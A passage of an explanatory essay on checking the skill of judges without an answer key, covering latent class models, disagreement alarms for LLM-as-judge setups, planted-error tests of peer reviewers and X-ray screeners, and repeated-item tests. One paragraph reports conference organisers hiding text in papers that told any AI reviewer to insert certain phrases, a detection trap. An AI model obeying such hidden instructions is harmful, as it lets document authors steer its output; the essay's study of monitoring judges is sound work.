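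R ÷ (2^(R−1) − 1)

The method needs two piles of work when there are two judges, but only one when there are three. The frequencies of the eight possible combinations of three verdicts give seven independent numbers, which matches the number of unknowns.

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for many judges, which they applied to doctors. It works roughly like this:

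1. Use the majority verdict as a first guess about each item.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing their verdicts with those guesses.
3. Work out again how likely each item is to be bad, giving more weight to the judges who now seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

The basic method soon reduces the influence of a careless judge among careful ones. But it assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If most of the judges share a blind spot, a judge who disagrees with them will lose influence, even if that judge is right.

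In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated 500 people taking five medical tests, and repeated this 1,000 times. Four of the tests tended to miss the same infected people, while the fifth made its mistakes independently and hardly ever raised a false alarm. When the analysis wrongly assumed that all five were independent, it made the fifth test look worse than it was. Its 95% intervals for the share of healthy people the fifth test cleared contained the true figure only 8% of the time, instead of about 95%. Presumably, when the fifth test found an infection that the other four had missed, the analysis tended to count it as a false alarm.

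A profession might misjudge its last competent member in the same way. If four inspectors no longer recognise a dangerous crack and the fifth still does, the fifth may be wrongly scored as someone who condemns sound buildings.

Even so, Keddie and colleagues found that assuming independence worked much better than treating one imperfect test as an answer key. When they used the fifth test as the key, the intervals for how many healthy people the other four tests cleared never contained the true figures.

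Researchers can allow for correlated errors, but each correlation is another unknown to estimate. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, explain that the data may then contain too little information for a unique answer. Dendukuri and Joseph say that with fewer than four tests, the estimates depend heavily on researchers' prior beliefs about the tests, however many people they examine.

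It helps to know why judges might make the same mistakes. Kadane analysed results from 3,551 people who had each taken four tests for chlamydia. Two of the tests look for the bacterium's DNA in a similar way, so he allowed their errors to be correlated in any way and treated the other tests as independent. His estimates were very close to those of an earlier team. This agreement supports both sets of estimates, as he says, but only weakly, because he used the same data and grouped the tests as they had.

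A researcher could similarly group inspectors by who trained them, without knowing how to judge walls. But this wouldn't help if all the inspectors had learned from the same manual.

### Alarms based on disagreement

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) takes a more cautious approach. It determines only which levels of accuracy the judges' verdicts rule out, without estimating how good the judges are or assuming that they are independent or better than chance.

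When judges disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake, even if no one knows the right answers. Suppose two inspectors each classify 100 buildings as safe or unsafe, and they disagree about 30. One of them must be wrong about each of those 30, so at least one inspector has made 15 or more mistakes and is right about at most 85% of the buildings. If they agree about all 100, though, they could both be right every time, wrong every time, or anything in between.

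With more judges or more possible verdicts, Corrada-Emmanuel uses a linear program, a standard technique for finding out whether any set of numbers satisfies a list of sums and limits. His example has 25 pairs of chatbot answers. Two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers, each say whether the first answer is better, the second is better or they tie. The program has to check whether both graders could be more than, say, 50% right about each of the three kinds of pair:

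1. It assumes totals for the unknown answer key, such as 8 pairs where the first answer is better, 9 where the second is better, and 8 ties.
2. It works out how many of each kind a grader could have got right. GPT-4 called only 3 pairs a tie, so it can't have been right about more than 3 of the 8 ties. A grader's right and wrong verdicts also have to add up to the number of verdicts they gave.
3. With these totals, GPT-4 is right about at most 37.5% of the ties, so it fails the requirement.
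4. The program repeats this for all 351 possible sets of totals, and raises the alarm only if at least one grader fails every time.

This version uses only how often each grader gave each verdict, so two graders with identical totals wouldn't trigger it even if they disagreed about every pair. A stronger version compares their verdicts pair by pair and can detect such disagreement.

### What "no false positives" covers

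Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, says that the alarms have no false positives. If an alarm goes off, at least one judge fails the requirement under every possible answer key. The alarm can't identify which judge is failing, because that may change from one possible key to another. A silent alarm doesn't show that the judges meet the requirement, since judges who are all terrible can easily leave it silent.

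The guarantee assumes that a right answer exists. Some pairs of chatbot answers may not have one, since the human experts who graded them agreed only about 80% of the time. In such cases, Corrada-Emmanuel suggests applying the method to the experts themselves, so that researchers who build an answer key from experts' votes also report the highest accuracy those experts could have, given how much they disagree. For example, if two experts choose between two verdicts and agree 80% of the time, they can't both be right more than 90% of the time.

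The guarantee also depends on doing the calculation correctly, and the published example seems to contain a mistake. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that an alarm set at any level above 46% would go off. In his data, the panel preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. Suppose the true totals were 6, 15 and 4. The panel could then have judged 5, 10 and 4 of these correctly, and GPT-4 could have judged 4, 15 and 3 correctly. These numbers fit both graders' totals, and each grader would be right at least two thirds of the time in every category. An alarm set at 50% should therefore not go off, and by the same rules it should go off only when set above two thirds.

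When Corrada-Emmanuel compared the graders with other human experts, both scored well below 50% on one kind of pair. GPT-4 was right about only one of seven ties. So the graders failed the requirement, but their totals alone didn't prove it.

### Losses that leave no trace in the verdicts

These methods are best at detecting judges who have become erratic. If one inspector starts to guess, her CWS will fall towards 1 and her gap will shrink towards zero, as long as her colleagues are still sound. If every inspector starts to guess, their CWS will still fall, and they will reject about the same share of a good pile as of a bad one. Two inspectors who toss coins will disagree on about half the buildings, so they can't both be right more than about 75% of the time.

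If the inspectors keep their skill but become more lenient, the Hui–Walter method can detect that too.

Suppose all the inspectors gradually stop looking for weak walls and start looking for rusty ones. Each still gives the same verdict when shown the same wall twice, so CWS stays high. They also agree with one another, so no disagreement reveals the change. If one pile has more rusty walls than the other, the Hui–Walter method will give the inspectors high accuracy estimates, because it will be measuring how well they detect rust instead of weakness.

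A better formula wouldn't solve this, because no calculation can tell two situations apart if they produce the same data. All three methods use only the verdicts, and competent inspectors would have given exactly the same verdicts if the rusty walls had been the weak ones. The driver who checked her fuel gauge against itself had the same problem, and checking it against a hundred gauges of the same make wouldn't have solved it.

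An inspector from another country who still looks for weak walls would disagree with the others, which would at least make the loss visible. But a calculation that assumed independent errors would probably give the majority's answer. Finding out who was right would require knowing the true condition of at least a few walls.

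## Testing judges with planted errors, repeated items and old work

One way to know what is wrong with a piece of work is to put the faults there on purpose. Researchers have done this with scientific papers, X-ray images and computer code, and then counted how many of the faults people caught.

### Errors planted in medical papers

In the 1990s, Fiona Godlee of the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish and added eight weaknesses to it. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and 221 returned reports. According to the researchers' abstract for the Peer Review Congress, the median reviewer commented on two of the eight. Smith (1997), then the journal's editor, adds in his editorial *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and 16% found none. Godlee and her colleagues published the study in 1998.

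One group of reviewers received the paper in the journal's usual way, without being told about the study, and the researchers found no significant difference between that group and the others. This is some evidence against the concern that reviewers try less hard when they know a paper is only an exercise.

A later trial at the same journal tested whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of medical trials, disguised their origins, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. One group then had a full day of training, another received a package to study at home, and a third got no training.

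| Major errors found, out of nine | Second paper | Third paper, about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Studied at home | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Day of training | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

Training helped a little on the second paper. By the third, the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's starting performance. A Cochrane review of ten studies likewise concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

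These counts may be too low, because a reviewer who has found enough to condemn a paper may stop looking. But stopping early can't fully explain the low counts. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) found that reviewers who didn't recommend rejection, and so had less reason to stop early, caught fewer errors than those who did. The error reviewers caught most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

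Every paper in the trial was bad, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have made the right recommendation every time. On the second paper, 92% of one trained group and 84% of the other recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Training may have made reviewers better at spotting bad papers, or just stricter. The trained reviewers named more of the planted errors, which suggests some real improvement, but nobody can calculate their d′ because the trial included no sound papers.

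The trial also depended on someone who knew which changes would ruin a study. Nick Black, a professor of health services research, created the test papers. Someone who didn't understand medical trials might have planted superficial errors, such as spelling mistakes, instead.

Machine learning researchers have done no better on this kind of test. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. GPT-4, now an old AI model, could identify some such flaws.

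### Fake bombs in real luggage

Many airports plant errors all day long. Their X-ray machines use a technique called threat image projection, which works roughly like this:

1. The software takes a picture of a gun, knife or bomb from a library and adds it to the X-ray of a passenger's bag.
2. The screener has a limited time to press a button if they see a threat.
3. If they press it, the machine tells them that the threat was a fake. If they don't, it tells them that they missed one.
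4. If they press the button when there was no fake, they have to check the bag as a possible real threat.

Almost all real bags are harmless, so the share a screener flags is close to their false-alarm rate. This lets an airport calculate the screener's d′, which the BMJ couldn't do for its reviewers. The fakes also give screeners regular feedback and make threats less rare. Making threats less rare probably helps, because people in the earlier luggage experiments missed many more targets when targets were rare.

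In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined whether airports could use this data to assess individual screeners. They recommended pooling a lot of it first, because each screener sees few fakes in a day and some fakes are much harder to spot than others. They also wanted a large library of fakes that represented the things screeners had to find. If an airport stopped updating its library, its screeners could get excellent scores every year and still miss a new kind of bomb.

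Good scores at reading X-rays don't guarantee a secure checkpoint either. In 2015, ABC News reported that American undercover teams had carried fake weapons and explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts also tested body scanners and hand searches, so they are weak evidence of how well staff read X-rays.

### Measuring what people catch without help

Gan and Gan, whose model showed how a good automated checker can leave its users less skilled, also propose a way to measure their unaided detection:

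1. Decide which kind of error people must catch, and what information they would still have if the checker failed.
2. Collect new cases that independent experts have already judged. If real errors are too rare, plant some in work that experts have otherwise verified.
3. Have the same people judge cases with the checker and without it. Count the good work they wrongly flag as well as the errors they catch.
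4. Calculate d′ for both conditions and square it. The difference between the squares is what the checker adds.
5. Run the checker alone on the same cases.
6. Repeat the test later with new cases, and record how much practice and training people had in between.

In one example, people have a d′ of 1.645 without the checker and 2.993 with it. The squares are about 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25 to squared d′. If the checker alone had a squared d′ of 9, people would be getting less from it than they could. They might be deferring to it instead of weighing its advice, or relying on the same clues as the checker. Testing the checker alone also shows whether it has got worse since the last test, which may happen unnoticed.

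Small tests are not very precise. Suppose an inspector catches 50 of 100 faulty designs and wrongly flags 5 of 100 clean ones, which gives her the d′ of 1.645. On another test of the same difficulty, she would probably get slightly different counts by luck. The usual approximation for how much this matters is:

variance of d′ = H(1 − H) ÷ (100 × h²) + F(1 − F) ÷ (100 × f²)

H is the share of faulty designs she catches and F is the share of clean ones she flags. The letters h and f stand for the height of the standard bell curve at z(H) and z(F). Here they are 0.399 and 0.103, so the variance is:

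0.016 + 0.045 = 0.061

The standard error is the square root of this, or about 0.25. Most of it comes from the clean designs. Catching 45 or 55 faulty designs would have changed her d′ by only about 0.13, while flagging 3 or 7 clean ones would have changed it by about 0.2. The bell curve is low that far from its middle, so a small change in the share of clean designs flagged moves z a long way. With 400 clean designs, the standard error would fall to about 0.16.

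A standard error of 0.25 means that her true d′ could be anywhere from about 1.15 to 2.15. If she kept flagging 5% of clean designs, she could be catching anywhere from 31% to 69% of the faulty ones. In Gan and Gan's example, one period without practice or training would lower her d′ only to about 1.53, and a single retest couldn't detect so small a drop.

A profession can measure its average skill more precisely than any one member can measure their own. If 25 inspectors each judged 200 different cases, the standard error of their average would be about 0.05. A decline they all shared might therefore show up in the average well before any one inspector could be sure of their own decline.

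The organisation still needs good judges to prepare the cases. If an expert wrongly certifies a design as clean and the inspector finds the fault, the test will count the correct finding as a false alarm.

### Three glasses from one bottle

Testers can show a judge the same item more than once even if they don't know which items are good. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) describes a test of this kind, run each year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four expert judges tasted 30 wines, three of them poured from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year.

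About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked.

Tasting thirty wines in a row would dull most people's palates, and a wine can taste different after a sweet one than after a sour one. Some of these judges might do better with fewer wines. But the competition awards its medals on the basis of these long tastings, so the judges' inconsistency affects the results whatever its cause.

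Anyone who can pour wine without giving hints can run this test. But a judge who always rewards sugar would pass it, like the inspector who went by rust. The test also can't show a decline unless someone ran it earlier.

### Two committees for the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the leading conferences on machine learning, have run a similar test on whole committees twice, seven years apart. In 2014, they chose about 10% of the submitted papers at random and gave each one to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that both committees finished reviewing:

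| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **First committee accepted** | 22 | 21 |
| **First committee rejected** | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%. Each would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

By 2021, the conference had more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the committees. They disagreed about 23% of the papers, compared with about 35% if they had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate. Again, each committee would have rejected about half of what the other accepted.

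So the growth of the field doesn't seem to have made the decisions noticeably more arbitrary, although the first experiment was too small to rule out a moderate change. The second experiment also found that a stricter conference would make more arbitrary decisions. One committee picked 29 papers for special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The organisers considered four papers that one committee had accepted to be fatally flawed.

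Cortes and Lawrence later counted citations to the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no clear link to citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores got more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but not the best ones, which resembles what Hodgson found with wine. The evidence is weaker for accepted papers because their scores were all fairly high, and a narrow range makes any link harder to see. Citations also partly reflect fashion and fame rather than quality.

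As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that chose papers by counting each paper's references would agree perfectly. The organisers could compare the two lists of decisions without special skill, but deciding which flaws were fatal required someone who understood the papers.

### Peer review since 2021

Conferences have since grown so much that the results from 2021 may no longer apply. NeurIPS had 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020. Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its committee to 28,000 people.

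More reviewers don't automatically provide more judgement. Between 2024 and 2025, ICLR, another large conference, more than doubled its reviewers while submissions rose by 60%. But it added only 32% more area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help make the decisions. Gan and Gan calculate that each area chair had 14.1 papers to handle, up from 11.6.

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) acknowledges that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced people and makes reviewing noisier. The chairs were still optimistic that they had maintained the standards of earlier years. They accepted 24.5% of the papers, about the usual share. But a steady acceptance rate doesn't show that standards held, because a conference can accept the best quarter of its papers every year even if the papers get worse.

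Many reviewers now also use AI. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that one detector classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as written entirely by AI and found signs of AI use in more than half. In 2022, a similar test labelled nearly all reviews as human. The exact figures are uncertain because detectors often mistake human reviews polished with AI for reviews written by AI.

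At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to one of the conference's two policies on AI use in reviewing. One banned AI, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the work. Average scores were almost identical, and the conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other.

This doesn't show that AI has no effect on reviewing, because reviewers in both groups reported breaking the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used AI anyway, and 36.5% of those allowed limited use said they had used it for something forbidden. The organisers had also hidden text in the papers that told any AI to include certain phrases in its review. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* says that about 2% of authors were caught this way and had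 their own papers rejected.

The experiment also compared scores and decisions, not how many flaws reviewers found, so we don't know whether reviewers who relied on AI missed more flaws or fewer. Planting an error in some of the papers under each policy would have been a more direct test.

The repeated-items test can also be used on AI reviewers. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-written reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, reviewed each paper ten times and gave identical scores for only 56.5% of the papers. This test is stricter than Hodgson's, in which judges tasted the repeated wine three times and only had to stay within one medal group. Voss also describes what amounted to an unintended planted-error test of human reviewers. The company GPTZero found more than 50 made-up claims in papers submitted to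 ICLR 2026, and several human reviewers had missed them.

A third experiment with two committees would show whether reviewers still agree as much as they did in 2021. But if many reviewers on both committees used the same AI model to help assess papers, they might agree more often even if their own judgment had become worse.

### Exam scripts from five decades

People in England have argued for decades about whether A-levels, the exams pupils take at about 18, have become easier. Ian Jones, Chris Wheadon and colleagues tried to settle this for mathematics in *Fifty Years of A-level Mathematics* (2016). They gave mathematics experts pairs of scripts from the 1960s, 1990s and 2010s and asked which script in each pair showed better mathematics.

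A statistical model can turn many such choices into a scale. It gives every script a number so that the gap between two numbers predicts how often judges will prefer one script to the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the numbers for the two scripts. Suppose judges prefer A to B three times out of four, so the odds are 3 to 1. The gap between a and b is then the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If they also prefer B to C three times out of four, the gap between A and C is about 2.2, and the model predicts that A will beat C nine times out of ten. Enough overlapping pairs can place a script from the 1960s and one from the 2010s on the same scale, even if no judge compares the two directly.

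This also keeps each judge's pass mark from affecting the result. A strict examiner and a lenient one might disagree about which scripts should pass, but each still has to choose the better of two.

The researchers found that the standard of work that earned a given grade fell between the 1960s and the 1990s, but found no evidence of a further fall after that. A recent script with a B was roughly as good as one from the 1960s with an E. Examiners may have recognised good mathematics as well as before but awarded the same grade for weaker work.

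The judges were all present-day, which could have biased the result in either direction. They might have undervalued topics that schools no longer teach, or overvalued them because they seemed unfamiliar. Older exams tended to have longer questions with fewer hints, so a good answer to one may look more impressive than an equally able student's answer to a modern question. The questions can also reveal a script's age, and a judge who already believed that exams had become easier might favour older scripts.

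If the judges had lost the skill, they would choose more or less at random. The model would then give all the scripts similar numbers, and a real fall in standards could look like no change. Researchers can check for this with scripts from the same year. If those with an A reliably beat those with an E, the judges can at least recognise differences that large.

Records of past judges' choices would also help. If mathematicians in the 1960s had compared a few hundred pairs and recorded their choices, researchers could give the same pairs to mathematicians today and see where the two groups differed. The test also depends on what people kept. Exam boards destroy most scripts, and the ones that survive may not be typical.

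### Questions with known answers

Old scripts have no official ranking, but experts can also answer questions about things that somebody has measured. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to use such answers to decide how much weight each expert should get. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, reviews how well it works. Suppose a government wants to know how long a new kind of bridge will last:

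1. Researchers ask each engineer about ten questions from the field whose answers they know but the engineers don't, such as the load at which certain test beams broke.
2. For each question, the engineer gives a low, a middle and a high number. The true answer should have a 5% chance of being below the low one, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.
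3. The researchers count where the true answers fell, and calculate how likely a mismatch at least that large would be if the engineer's percentages were right. This is the engineer's accuracy score.
4. They multiply it by a score for how narrow the engineer's ranges were, since anyone can be right by saying that a beam will hold between one kilogram and a million tonnes.
5. Engineers whose accuracy is too low get no weight. The others' answers about the new bridge count in proportion to their scores.

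If two engineers each give a low, middle and high number for ten questions, their accuracy scores depend on where the true answers fall. The first engineer scores about 0.68 if one answer falls below the low number, four between low and middle, and five between middle and high. The second scores about 0.002 if three fall below the low number, two between low and middle, two between middle and high, and three above the high number. The second engineer was much too confident, because nine of the ten answers should have fallen between the low and high numbers and only four did.

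A ten-question test can still rank people in the wrong order. Cooke calculates that an expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time will beat a perfectly calibrated expert in 14% of ten-question tests and 24% of five-question tests.

Researchers have disagreed about whether weighting experts by their scores improves predictions on questions that played no part in setting the weights. In 2008, Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, set the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. The weighted predictions beat equally weighted ones in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. A similar test of 40 studies the next year found no significant difference.

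Cooke replied that this procedure is unfair. It tends to give extra weight to whoever was wrong about the question left out. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance on every toss of a coin and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. They deserve equal weight, which would make the combined forecast 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look better, so that expert gets four fifths of the weight and the forecast for heads rises to 68%. The procedure then scores this forecast on the tail it removed.

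A larger analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues avoided this by splitting the questions in every possible way. Cooke reports that weighting experts by score did better in 45 of 62 studies, and that its combined score for accuracy and narrowness was typically about two and a half times as high. This is fairly good evidence that experts who do well on some questions in their field will do well on others. But Cooke is assessing his own method, and most of these tests only check performance on more questions with known answers. Few studies could check the forecasts people actually needed, because the results would arrive too late.

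The choice of questions also matters a lot. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts and found that the questions accounted for much more of the variation than the experts did. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 questions, and on one question the truth was at or above the high number given by 18 of them. Reweighting the experts can't do much about a mistake that almost all of them share.

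The person running this test doesn't need to know how to judge bridges, because the answers come from measurements. But somebody has to know which measurements are relevant to the new bridge. Engineers who can predict when a steel beam will break may be no good at predicting how a new plastic will age. If the whole profession has got worse, the method will still identify the best of those who remain. Their accuracy scores might reveal the decline if somebody had asked earlier engineers equally hard questions and kept the results.

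### Preparing the tests in time

A profession that still has good judges could prepare these tests for its successors. Bridge engineers might put 2,000 designs in a sealed archive, some sound and some with faults they had planted or confirmed. If an authority used 200 every five years and never reused one, the archive would last about fifty years. The authority would need to keep the designs sealed, because several reviewers in the BMJ trial looked up the test papers and realised where they came from.

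The archive should include some faults that only the best engineers can find. If it had only obvious faults, engineers could lose a lot of skill before their scores fell. It should also record why each design is good or bad. A later engineer who disagrees with an answer could then check whether the building code has changed, the original experts made a mistake, or the engineer is wrong.

A field that starts testing its judges too late can still run some of these tests. Software testers plant faults automatically, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus sign in a working program, so they don't need an expert to choose each one. Inspectors can judge the same walls twice, or judge old buildings whose fate somebody recorded. Such tests might show that a profession's judges are bad, but not whether earlier judges were any better.

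Like the labelled cases used to test AI judges, even a well-made archive will go out of date unless people who can already judge designs in new materials keep adding to it.
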